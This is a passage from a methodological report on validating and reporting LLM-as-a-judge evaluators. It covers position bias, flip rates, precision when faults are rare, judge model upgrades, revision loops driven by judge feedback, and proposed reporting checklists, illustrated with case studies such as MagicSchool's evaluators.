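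With a standard prompt, 18 models tested on 20 real datasets passed in 35% of the combinations of model and dataset. Counting a pass with any of up to five prompting methods raises this to 47%, but trying several prompts also makes a pass by chance more likely. The task mattered most, since every judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews and none passed on a set about persuasion. On one dataset that also had independent correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

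The new test works badly when human raters barely agree with each other, because the allowance grows as they disagree more. A judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend running the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect a mistake that the judge and the raters share.

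A pass also applies only to the kind of material tested. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, ran Calderon and colleagues' test on GPT-5.4-mini as a grader of case solutions. Compared with a single expert's grades, the model beat 60% of the reviewers on solutions written by people and none on solutions written by language models. There were only five reviewers, so the figures are rough. Even so, a team that tested its judge on old human work could be wrong to rely on it for grading AI output.

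### Choosing a judge by the figure it will produce

Teams often choose the judge that best predicts which of two answers people prefer, then use it to report the share of answers that are good enough. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) measures the resulting error. It uses about 4,500 test ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks, given by workers with experience in the relevant occupation. On the nine-point rating scale, 7 or higher meant that the response was usable without edits.

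A judge can rank responses perfectly and still get the share of usable ones wrong. In one illustration, a worker with paralegal experience scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is identical, but the worker finds three summaries usable and the judge finds none.

The real judges differed almost as much. Workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the 33 judge configurations accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge on half the tasks and checked it on the other half. When they chose the judge by its accuracy on pairs, its acceptance share was off by an average of 10.5 percentage points. Choosing by the error in acceptance share reduced this to 5.8 points and lowered pair accuracy by only about 2 points.

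Choosing the judge whose average score was closest to the workers' gave the largest error, 17.3 points. That judge's scores bunched near the cut-off, so a tiny shift in the average pushed many responses over it.

Even the better choice left an error of nearly 6 points, so a team that needs the acceptance share should still correct it with human labels, as the previous section described. Lyu and Thompson found that such a correction almost eliminated the error in the overall share. Using the acceptance rate from the labelled data alone did so too, which means the judge added very little information about that figure.

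When ranking responses, the best judge got 65.8% of pairs right. A simple statistical model that used only the words in each response, trained on 36,649 worker ratings, got 64.3%. An organisation with that many old ratings might not need a language model to rank responses. Each response had only one worker's rating, so some of the disagreement with the ratings comes from individual taste.

### Rare failures

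When faults are rare, even an accurate judge can raise mostly false alarms, as in the blocking example in the first section. If one output in 1,000 has a serious fault, and the judge catches every fault but also wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs, only 9% of its flags are correct. This share is called precision. For precision to reach 50%, the false-alarm rate has to fall to 0.1%.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company uses 21 automated evaluators, each of which checks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or a mishandled student crisis. Their flags go to analysts, who decide whether the product needs changing. A separate system handles real-time moderation. Over six months, the evaluators flagged about 140,000 outputs as failures, and a second judge disagreed with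 94% of those verdicts.

The team chose the judge model separately for each evaluator and rewrote the instructions so that only clear, material failures counted. It also ran many of the evaluators several times on the same output and raised a main alert only if every run failed it. On 2,482 synthetic cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. This raised precision from 0.6% to 48.9%.

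An evaluator can raise fewer flags by missing more failures, so the team also needed to check what the evaluators missed. Random sampling would have been impractical, because at one fault per 1,000 outputs, people would have to read about 30,000 outputs to find 30 faults. The team instead wrote 570 severe failures, 12 to 79 for each evaluator, and had people confirm every one. The revised evaluators caught all of them. Before the changes, the weakest evaluator had caught 73%.

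This is good evidence that the evaluators still catch blatant failures after the changes, but it doesn't establish a 100% detection rate. An evaluator that catches 12 out of 12 could have a true detection rate as low as 73.5%, and one that catches 79 out of 79 could have a rate as low as 95.4%. Rohlfs and colleagues also say that the test doesn't cover moderate failures, which unanimous voting is most likely to miss. If a judge fails a borderline output 90% of the time, five independent runs will all fail it only 59% of the time. Repeated runs usually agree more often than independent runs would, so the real loss should be smaller. Split votes remain on record at a lower priority.

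The precision figures are also somewhat inflated, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases and checked the old flags partly automatically but the new flags entirely by hand. Still, correcting for these problems could not plausibly erase an eighty-fold improvement.

The tradeoff was reasonable because analysts' time was scarce and a missed flag didn't directly expose a student to anything. Rohlfs and colleagues say the same voting rule would be wrong for a front-line moderation system.

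### What fixed pass marks miss

Many validation methods end in a fixed pass mark, so the team doesn't have to weigh the consequences of the judge's errors. Norman and colleagues, whose protocol the next section covers, require a position bias below 0.10 before anyone calls a highly repeatable judge reliable. The invented judge passes with a position bias of 0.09, although 30% of its verdicts change with the answer order.

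The same judge fails a different mark, the minimum reliability score of 0.65 that KC proposed. With 75% accuracy, 70% consistency and an 18-point gap between the two orders, the invented judge scores

(0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.70) × (1 − 0.8 × 0.18) = 0.62,

provided that it doesn't favour padded answers.

Neither result helps much in deciding whether to rely on this judge. If an error is as bad as doing one extra review, using the judge alone is the best option, even though it fails KC's mark. If an error is as bad as doing 50 extra reviews, people should check every pair, even though the judge passes the mark for position bias.

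*Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses two tests. A judge's scores must have a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, and its average kappa must then fall within one standard deviation of the average between human raters. The first test doesn't detect the problem with the judge of the five case summaries, which has a correlation of exactly 1 with the worker but would accept none of the summaries. The second test is better because it depends on how well people agree on the same task, but it still doesn't account for the consequences of the judge's errors.

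A pass mark also makes small samples look more decisive than they are. With a few dozen labels, a judge whose true score is 0.72 can easily score above or below 0.70. Unell and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing which items people label. They have several language models score everything, then look for a small sample on which the models agree about as much as they do on the full set. Compared with random samples, this cut the average error in estimated reliability by 18.7%. But in single trials of the pass-or-fail decision, it beat random selection only 57% of the time.

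The one advantage of a pass mark is that a team that sets it before the test can't lower it after a disappointing result. The team can keep this advantage by deriving the mark from its own costs before the test. If an error costs as much as five human reviews, for example, the judge should take over a group of cases only if its error rate is less than 20 percentage points above the human rate.

### When a test result expires

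A test result applies only to the judge model that was tested, so it no longer applies when the model changes. At MagicSchool, a vendor's upgrade to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a single day. The team had to spend time establishing that the outputs had not become worse.

A newer or larger model isn't necessarily a better judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested upgrades to larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and to the next release of MiniMax's M2. It made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models on three sets of answer pairs. Only two showed a reliable gain after correction for multiple tests, both for the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. On one of the three sets, the largest Qwen3 model scored slightly lower than the smallest. MiniMax M2.7, one of the stronger judges, still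 changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when the answers swapped places.

Two releases of a judge may not be interchangeable even if the newer one shows no clear gain. Two judges that are both 85% accurate can disagree on up to 30% of pairs if they make mistakes on different pairs. Replacing one with the other could change which system wins a comparison, and would make the old confidence thresholds and error rates unreliable.

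Adding more votes from the same judge does not replace retesting. Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from a Qwen3 model almost always made the same errors. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

The easiest safeguard is to keep the labelled test pairs and rerun them in both orders whenever the judge's model, prompt or verdict-parsing code changes. For a major replacement, the team should run the old and new judges side by side for a while to see which changes in its scores come from the judge.

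Old labels can't show whether the outputs being judged have changed. A team should also have people check a small random sample of the verdicts it normally accepts without review. If reviewers see only escalated cases, the judge's error rate on the rest could double without anyone noticing. If a judge was good enough for sorting drafts but its verdicts start to block releases, the team should decide again whether to rely on it, even if the judge hasn't changed.

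### When verdicts trigger automatic revisions

Some systems send a judge's criticism back to the model that wrote the answer, which then revises it with no person involved. A wrong verdict can make a good answer worse, and the judge then criticizes the worse version in the next round.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with writing tasks whose constraints a program could check. The model's first answers met 84% of the constraints. After it revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the task, they met only 70%, and they got worse with each round. The model's answers met 87% when it was told to revise without feedback, and 90% when it was given a correct list of the constraints it had missed.

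A judge in this setting could therefore add at most about three points over simply asking for a revision, but a badly informed judge took away 17. False complaints are especially harmful because the first answers already met most of the constraints, so a revision could break many more of them than it could fix.

Many organisations hide part of the task from a judge, because a standard judge prompt includes the user's request but leaves out the system's own instructions or company policy. Few would hide the whole task, but showing the judge the request without these constraints did nearly as much damage. Answers to factual questions also got worse when the judge saw the question but not the source material. On arithmetic, the loss was small enough to be due to chance.

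Paying for a stronger judge is a poor substitute for showing the judge the source. In a separate test, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten checked whether claims matched their sources. The worst judge had a balanced accuracy of 78% when it could see the source, while the best had 59% without it.

Before using a judge's feedback to revise answers, a team should give the judge every requirement the answer must meet, then compare three versions on its own tasks: the original answer, a revision made with the judge's feedback, and a revision made after a plain request to revise. If the feedback doesn't produce better revisions than the plain request, the team should leave it out.

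## What a report on a judge should contain

An organisation can make these decisions about someone else's judge only if the people who tested it published enough detail. Most published work that relies on judges leaves out much of that detail.

### What reports state now

The largest count is in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), which covers 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used an automated judge, compared with 46% of those from 2025. Of the 679 papers that used a judge, 254 (37%) compared its verdicts with human ones. Another 179 also used human raters but reported no comparison, although in about three-quarters of these the judge and the raters applied at least one of the same criteria.

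The paper's abstract gives a figure of under 8%, but this counts all 3,334 papers, most of which didn't use a judge. The 37% may be slightly low. The researchers used language models to read the papers, and a check against human readers found that about 16% of the papers the models marked as using a judge didn't use one. If 16% of the 679 were also marked wrongly, the validated share would be roughly 45%.

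Smaller audits in narrower fields had similar results. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) reviewed papers on how well language models can signal their own uncertainty. Of the 61 that graded answers automatically, 14 (23%) checked the grader against human judgments, though many of these graders were simple text-matching scores, not language models. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies involved no human experts.

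Few papers report tests of answer order. Three of the 49 healthcare studies tested for position bias, but only seven of the 49 compared answers in pairs, so the test did not apply to most of them. Anand's audit of win-rate papers is stronger evidence because order could affect every result in it. Fewer than one in six of those papers reported controlling for order.

Nobody seems to have counted how many reports give a judge's separate error rates or a margin of error for its accuracy. Fiedler says it is common practice to publish raw judge scores without intervals, but gives no count.

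Reports on AI evaluations in general also lack detail. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results, whether or not a judge produced them. For 96.5% of the model and test combinations, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature. Where developers and outside evaluators had reported on the same tests, the developers reported 0.0% of these settings and the outside evaluators reported 16.6%.

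### Two reports that give the awkward details

Some recent papers do much better. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used an automated pipeline, with a judge as its last stage, to decide whether citations written by language models were real. It reports a first accuracy figure of 96% for the pipeline, but also that 88% of the citations in that check were real. A checker that always answered "real" would have scored 88%. The pipeline got four more citations right than that, which could have been luck.

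The researcher then ran a larger check that included 73 fabricated citations. The pipeline's accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 55% for always answering "real", and it caught 78% of the fabrications (interval 67% to 86%). The 72% is far better evidence for the pipeline than the 96%, because this time its lead over always answering "real" was too large to be explained by chance. The researcher also discloses that one person supplied all the human labels.

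*SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with the norms of research integrity, shows why a report needs human labels as well as a second judge. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 96.3% of the responses on which both gave a usable verdict. Three people labelled a sample of 1,000 responses, and each judge matched the human majority on about 91% of them. If their errors had been independent, the judges would have agreed at most 84% of the time. They probably made many of the same mistakes, although the human majority may also have been wrong on some responses. The paper also reports that Opus 4.7 returned no usable verdict on 4.5% of all responses, compared with 0.5% for GPT-5.5.

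Under *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025), agreement between models is not sufficient validation, and a single human rater is acceptable only for simple labels that involve little conflict over values.

### What researchers have proposed

Norman and colleagues published the shortest general-purpose list in June 2026. Their Minimum Viable Validation Protocol gives a team five steps to complete before it deploys a judge:

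- Report Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and make it the headline figure.
- Run every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
- Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off so that the software can't return a stored verdict.
- Use at least two test sets, one labelled by preference and one by correctness.
- If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

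The second step has a weakness, because a judge with low position bias can still have a high flip rate, as MiniMax M2.7 did. Norman and colleagues measured flip rates in their study but left them out of the protocol. The third step suits judges that will run at temperature 0, but many don't. Zhu, for instance, ran Claude Haiku 4.5 at the provider's default of 1.0. The protocol also doesn't require teams to test the judge on their own material.

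Fiedler's checklist, from May 2026, is for teams that use a judge to publish a score or compare two systems. It has seven items. A report should:

- say whether the score is raw or corrected, and name the correction
- distinguish the score of one system from a comparison between systems
- give the size of the calibration set and say whether several systems share it
- give intervals and say which sources of randomness they cover
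- give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, with intervals
- for comparisons, give the difference in J between the systems
- weaken the claim if these figures look bad.

The last item is the most unusual because it concerns the conclusion as well as the numbers. Fiedler warns against choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable estimate.

Zhu's four reporting lines, from September 2026, cover reliability statistics borrowed from educational testing. Wherever such a statistic appears, the first line describes the test set, including how widely its answers vary in quality. The second gives the value that error-free labels would produce on the same answers. The third keeps a statistic called the dependability index separate from any accuracy figure, because both run from 0 to 1 and are easily confused. At one pass mark in Zhu's experiment, the judge's pass-or-fail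 decisions were 93% accurate, but its dependability index was 0.60, and the index for error-free labels was only 0.54. The fourth line gives the judge's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection, overall and for each point on the checklist. Only this line describes the judge directly, as Zhu acknowledges, so a team short of time should start there.

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) is the most comprehensive proposal, a set of five forms with 45 questions. The forms cover the context, the evaluation criteria, trials of different prompts and models, the final judge, and the evaluation of its verdicts. They include questions that the statistical lists leave out, such as who will use the results, what harm a wrong result could do, and whether anyone should try to measure the quality in question. Chehbouni and colleagues developed them with three uses in mind: summarising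 text, training models to be safe, and labelling data. Their weakness, the opposite of the protocol's, is that a team can answer "yes" to "Have you tested your LLJ for reliability?" without giving any numbers.

Other researchers have made shorter lists. Yang, Hou and Yang want reports to state which items the judge saw, how far its verdicts shift when the prompt or answer order changes, and whether the errors of combined judges overlap. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues add two questions to a general checklist: whether the team validated the judge separately for each criterion, and whether it kept human experts for the criteria on which judges do badly. They ask the first question because judges matched people fairly well on overall quality, but their typical correlation with people on fluency and coherence was around 0.4 or lower.

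Evaluation Cards, by Reuel and colleagues, are records of whole evaluations rather than of judges specifically. Software builds each record from existing databases, then flags missing settings, gaps in documentation, results that only one party has reported, and scores that differ between parties.

### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide to automated tests of language models on 30 January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. The guide, NIST AI 800-2, is voluntary and covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. NIST does not seem to have published a final version, and guidance published in July still linked to the draft.

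That July guidance came from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The Network's *Best Practice*, written for outside organisations that test AI models, builds on the NIST draft. It advises evaluators to validate a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, check it for bias, report uncertainty, and log the judge's verdicts along with the model versions, prompts and settings. It doesn't mention answer order, but it mostly concerns judges that grade one answer at a time, so there is usually no order to swap.

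### How the proposals compare

The table shows which items each proposal covers. "Not by name" means that a general question, such as one about bias or reliability, could prompt a team to include the item. The table leaves out Evaluation Cards because they don't deal specifically with judges.

| Item | Norman and colleagues | Fiedler | Zhu | Chehbouni and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
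| Judge version and prompt | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Source of labels | Partly: two kinds of test set | Partly: calibration design | Partly: make-up of the test set | Partly: how the team built the test set | Yes |
| Results in both orders | Yes, as position bias | No | No | Not by name | Not by name |
| Error rates by type | No | Yes | Yes | Not by name | No |
| Intervals | No | Yes | Yes | Partly: statistical analysis where appropriate | Yes |
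| Repeat runs | Yes, at least three | Partly: whether intervals include them | No | Not by name | Partly: mainly of the model under test |
| Intended use | No | Partly: one score or a comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry date | No | No | No | Partly: plans to maintain or retire the judge | No |

Some of these gaps are reasonable, since Fiedler and Zhu wrote mainly about judges that grade single answers. But a team that followed any one proposal exactly could still leave out something essential. Combining the protocol of Norman and colleagues with Fiedler's checklist would cover most of the statistics, but not the prompt, the purpose or the date.

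None of the five proposals includes the flip rate. None requires the share of ties and unreadable verdicts, which can make a large difference to a result, as the unreadable outputs did in Zhu's experiment. The proposals also don't require the rate at which the human raters agreed with each other, which readers need in order to tell how high a judge could have scored.

No proposal sets a date after which a judge's test results expire. Norman and colleagues ran all their tests within five weeks and call the results a snapshot, because providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. None of the 49 healthcare studies tested whether a judge's verdicts stayed stable over time.

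### A half-page report

Suppose a company says that the invented judge from the earlier sections is "84% accurate". This is true for a test in which every correct answer came first. The table gives a fuller report on the same judge, with some details made up to complete it. The last column shows what a reader can decide from each line.

| Line | Entry | What a reader can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Model M, version of 1 October 2026; prompt 4, attached; temperature 0 | Whether this is the judge now in use |
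| Use | Choosing which of two draft replies a support worker sees first | Whether their own use is similar, and how much an error would matter |
| Test set | 100 pairs chosen at random from November 2026, one per customer question; nobody used them to write the prompt | Whether the pairs resemble their own |
| Labels | Two reviewers checked each pair against company policy and agreed on 91; a third settled the other 9 | How far to trust the labels |
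| Accuracy | 75% over both orders (interval 68% to 82%); 84% with the correct answer first, 66% with it second | Whether the judge beats guessing and the available alternatives |
| Answer order | Verdict changed on 30 pairs after a swap, and on 5 in a repeat without a swap | Whether to run both orders in daily use, and how many reviewers that would require |
| Consistent verdicts | 60 of 70 right (interval 76% to 92%) | Whether to act on these without review |
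| Raw counts | Right in both orders 60; wrong in both 10; first answer both times 24; second answer both times 6 | Whether the other figures add up |
| Missing verdicts | No ties allowed; all 200 verdicts readable | Whether the accuracy covers every pair |
| Retest | By 1 June 2027, or when the model, prompt or parsing code changes | Whether the result still applies |

The extra lines can change a decision. Suppose a wrong verdict costs as much as five human reviews. A manager who knows only the 84% accuracy figure would expect 16 wrong verdicts per 100 pairs, which would cost as much as 80 reviews. Under the previous section's assumptions, having people check every pair costs as much as 125 reviews, so the manager would let the judge work alone. But with the answers in random order, the judge makes 25 errors per 100 pairs, which also cost as much as 125 reviews. Running both orders and sending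 the 30 flipped pairs to people costs as much as 87.5 reviews. The 84% was accurate for the test that produced it, but relying on it alone would lead the manager to choose the wrong option.

For a judge that grades single answers, the middle of the report should give sensitivity and specificity, each with its own interval, instead of results for the two orders. The raw counts should show how many good answers the judge accepted and rejected, and how many bad ones. These counts also show how many good and bad answers the test contained, the detail that discredited the 96% figure in the fake-citation study. If the company publishes a corrected score for one of its systems, this part of the report should also include Fiedler's items on the calibration set.

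The retest date is a judgment call, since there is little evidence on how quickly judges' results go out of date. A small monthly check makes the choice less important. If reviewers look at 50 of the consistent verdicts each month, they should expect about 7 to be wrong. Finding 13 or more would be a good reason to retest early, because that would happen only about 2% of the time if the error rate hadn't changed. If the rate had doubled, a single month's check would find that many about 70% of the time.

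This is enough for most everyday uses, such as sorting drafts, ordering a queue or comparing versions of a prompt. For even less important uses, a team could drop the lines on consistent verdicts and raw counts.

### What to add when errors can do serious harm

A judge that screens medical advice or blocks dangerous outputs needs a longer report. Li, Akhtar and colleagues propose stricter checks for healthcare, organised around validity, safety and accountability, with three tiers of clinical risk. One of their main concerns is that a judge may miss the same errors as the system it grades. In 27 of their 49 studies, the only judges were models from OpenAI's GPT family. If a GPT model also wrote the clinical text, both models may lack the same medical knowledge, and their agreement would not reveal the gap. A report on a high-stakes judge should therefore state whether the judge and the tested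 system come from the same model family, and should include labels from experts in the subject.

The report should also list all the information the judge saw. None of the healthcare studies assessed whether judges considered a patient's circumstances, yet advice that is sound for most patients can be dangerous for someone taking a particular medicine.

Average error rates are not enough for these uses. The report should give separate rates for each important group of cases, such as languages or patient groups, and for the most harmful kinds of failure. If such failures are too rare to find by sampling, the team can write test cases for them, as the MagicSchool team did, and report how many the judge caught.

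The team should also check how the judge affects the final result, because the same error rate can distort that result a little or a lot. Ilia and Aziz tested this with seven methods for estimating a model's confidence in its answers, which should be high for correct answers and low for wrong ones. They ranked the methods in twelve combinations of model and question set, first using human labels for correctness and then using labels from automated graders of varying quality.

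The method that was best according to people kept an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 with good graders, but with the worst graders its average rank fell to fourth or lower in nine of the twelve combinations. Grader quality only roughly predicted the damage, which also depended on whether the errors fell on answers with high or low confidence. A team can check for this problem by repeating its final analysis on the human-labelled items and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

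A high-stakes report should also describe the judges and prompts the team tried and rejected, as Chehbouni and colleagues ask. A team that tries 20 prompts on the same 100 pairs and reports the best score will overstate how well that prompt works. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and reporting results from another avoids this. The International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test. With only 100 labelled pairs, that split would leave 20 to 30 for the final test, too few to give a usable estimate of accuracy. The Network says the percentages are only a starting point and that the absolute number of items matters more. A small team should tune on a couple of dozen pairs and keep the rest for the final test.

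### The cost to small teams

Forty-five questions are a lot for a team of three, and the International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize. But most of the work is labelling, which a team has to do anyway to know whether its judge works. At five minutes a pair, two reviewers who each label 100 pairs need about 17 hours in total. Running the judge again with the answers swapped costs a dollar or two, and filling in the half-page report should take less than an hour.

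Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a method for deciding how much labelling to do. The judge rates every item and people rate a sample, with more human ratings for the kinds of item on which the judge's ratings are a poor guide. Kim's formulas give the number of ratings of each kind that a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Kim uses the judge to supplement human ratings, and contrasts this with the current habit of citing only an agreement figure to justify replacing them.

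A team that can't get any labels can still report the judge's flip rate and the results of repeat runs, and write "not measured" beside accuracy. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues also allow a team to cite the judge's result on a public test set if one covers the same criterion. This takes little work, but it is weaker evidence because a judge's rank can change a lot from one test set to another.

### Box-ticking and selective reporting

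A form can also make a poor judge look respectable. The invented judge passes the protocol's check on position bias, so a company could truthfully announce this without mentioning how often the verdicts depend on the order. Yes-or-no questions are even easier for a company to answer without learning anything about the judge. The best protection is to require numbers, preferably raw counts, so that readers can calculate figures the company left out. From the four counts in the half-page report, anyone can work out the accuracy in each order, the flip rate and the position bias.

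Companies may also adopt only the parts of a standard that make them look good. One vendor could report kappa and leave out answer order, while another reports perfect repeatability and leaves out accuracy. In Reuel and colleagues' data, developers reported none of the basic settings that outsiders sometimes gave, which shows that people with an interest in the result don't necessarily volunteer the details. Selective reporting is harder if the core of the report is a fixed set of lines and vendors must write "not measured" on any line they would otherwise leave blank. A buyer can then see that a vendor never tested the judge with the answers swapped, and can ask for that test or run it on a few dozen pairs.

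### Fixing the measures too early

Researchers still disagree about which statistics are best, so a reporting standard could lock in a poor choice. Norman and colleagues want kappa as the headline figure, while Collot and colleagues argue for balanced accuracy.

The conflicting evidence on length bias is more worrying. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and the verdicts of their 21 judges, and they recommend giving length bias less prominence in future validation. They caution that they used a single prompt and a single way of measuring the bias. In Anand's data, however, length was still clearly linked to systems' scores. If a standards body had dropped length checks in June 2026, it might have removed a check that many teams need.

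It makes sense to standardise the records before the statistics, because a team that keeps every verdict with its answer order, label and prompt version can calculate a new measure years later without repeating the test. Norman and colleagues plan to release all their verdicts in this form, with the judges' written reasons. A company that can't publish its customers' messages can still publish the counts, which contain no private text.

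### Whether forms change what people report

Reuel and colleagues note that evaluators have not widely adopted AI documentation forms that they must fill in by hand. They built Evaluation Cards, which software fills in from existing records, but the typical card across the tests in their collection was only 10.7% complete. Part of this shortfall is unavoidable because they drew up their list of fields after most of the tests came out. The shortfall also shows a limit of automation, since software can't extract details that nobody recorded.

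Judges are easier to report on in one respect, because the team's own software already holds much of the required information. A testing tool could record the model version, prompt, settings, flips, repeat runs and unreadable verdicts every time it runs. People would still have to write the lines on intended use, labels and the retest date, which would take a few minutes.

Vendors have little reason to publish a figure of 75% when they can truthfully advertise 84%, so better reporting will probably depend on the people who receive the reports. Journal reviewers can ask for results from both answer orders before they accept a paper, and companies can require the half-page report before they buy a judge or use one to block a release.
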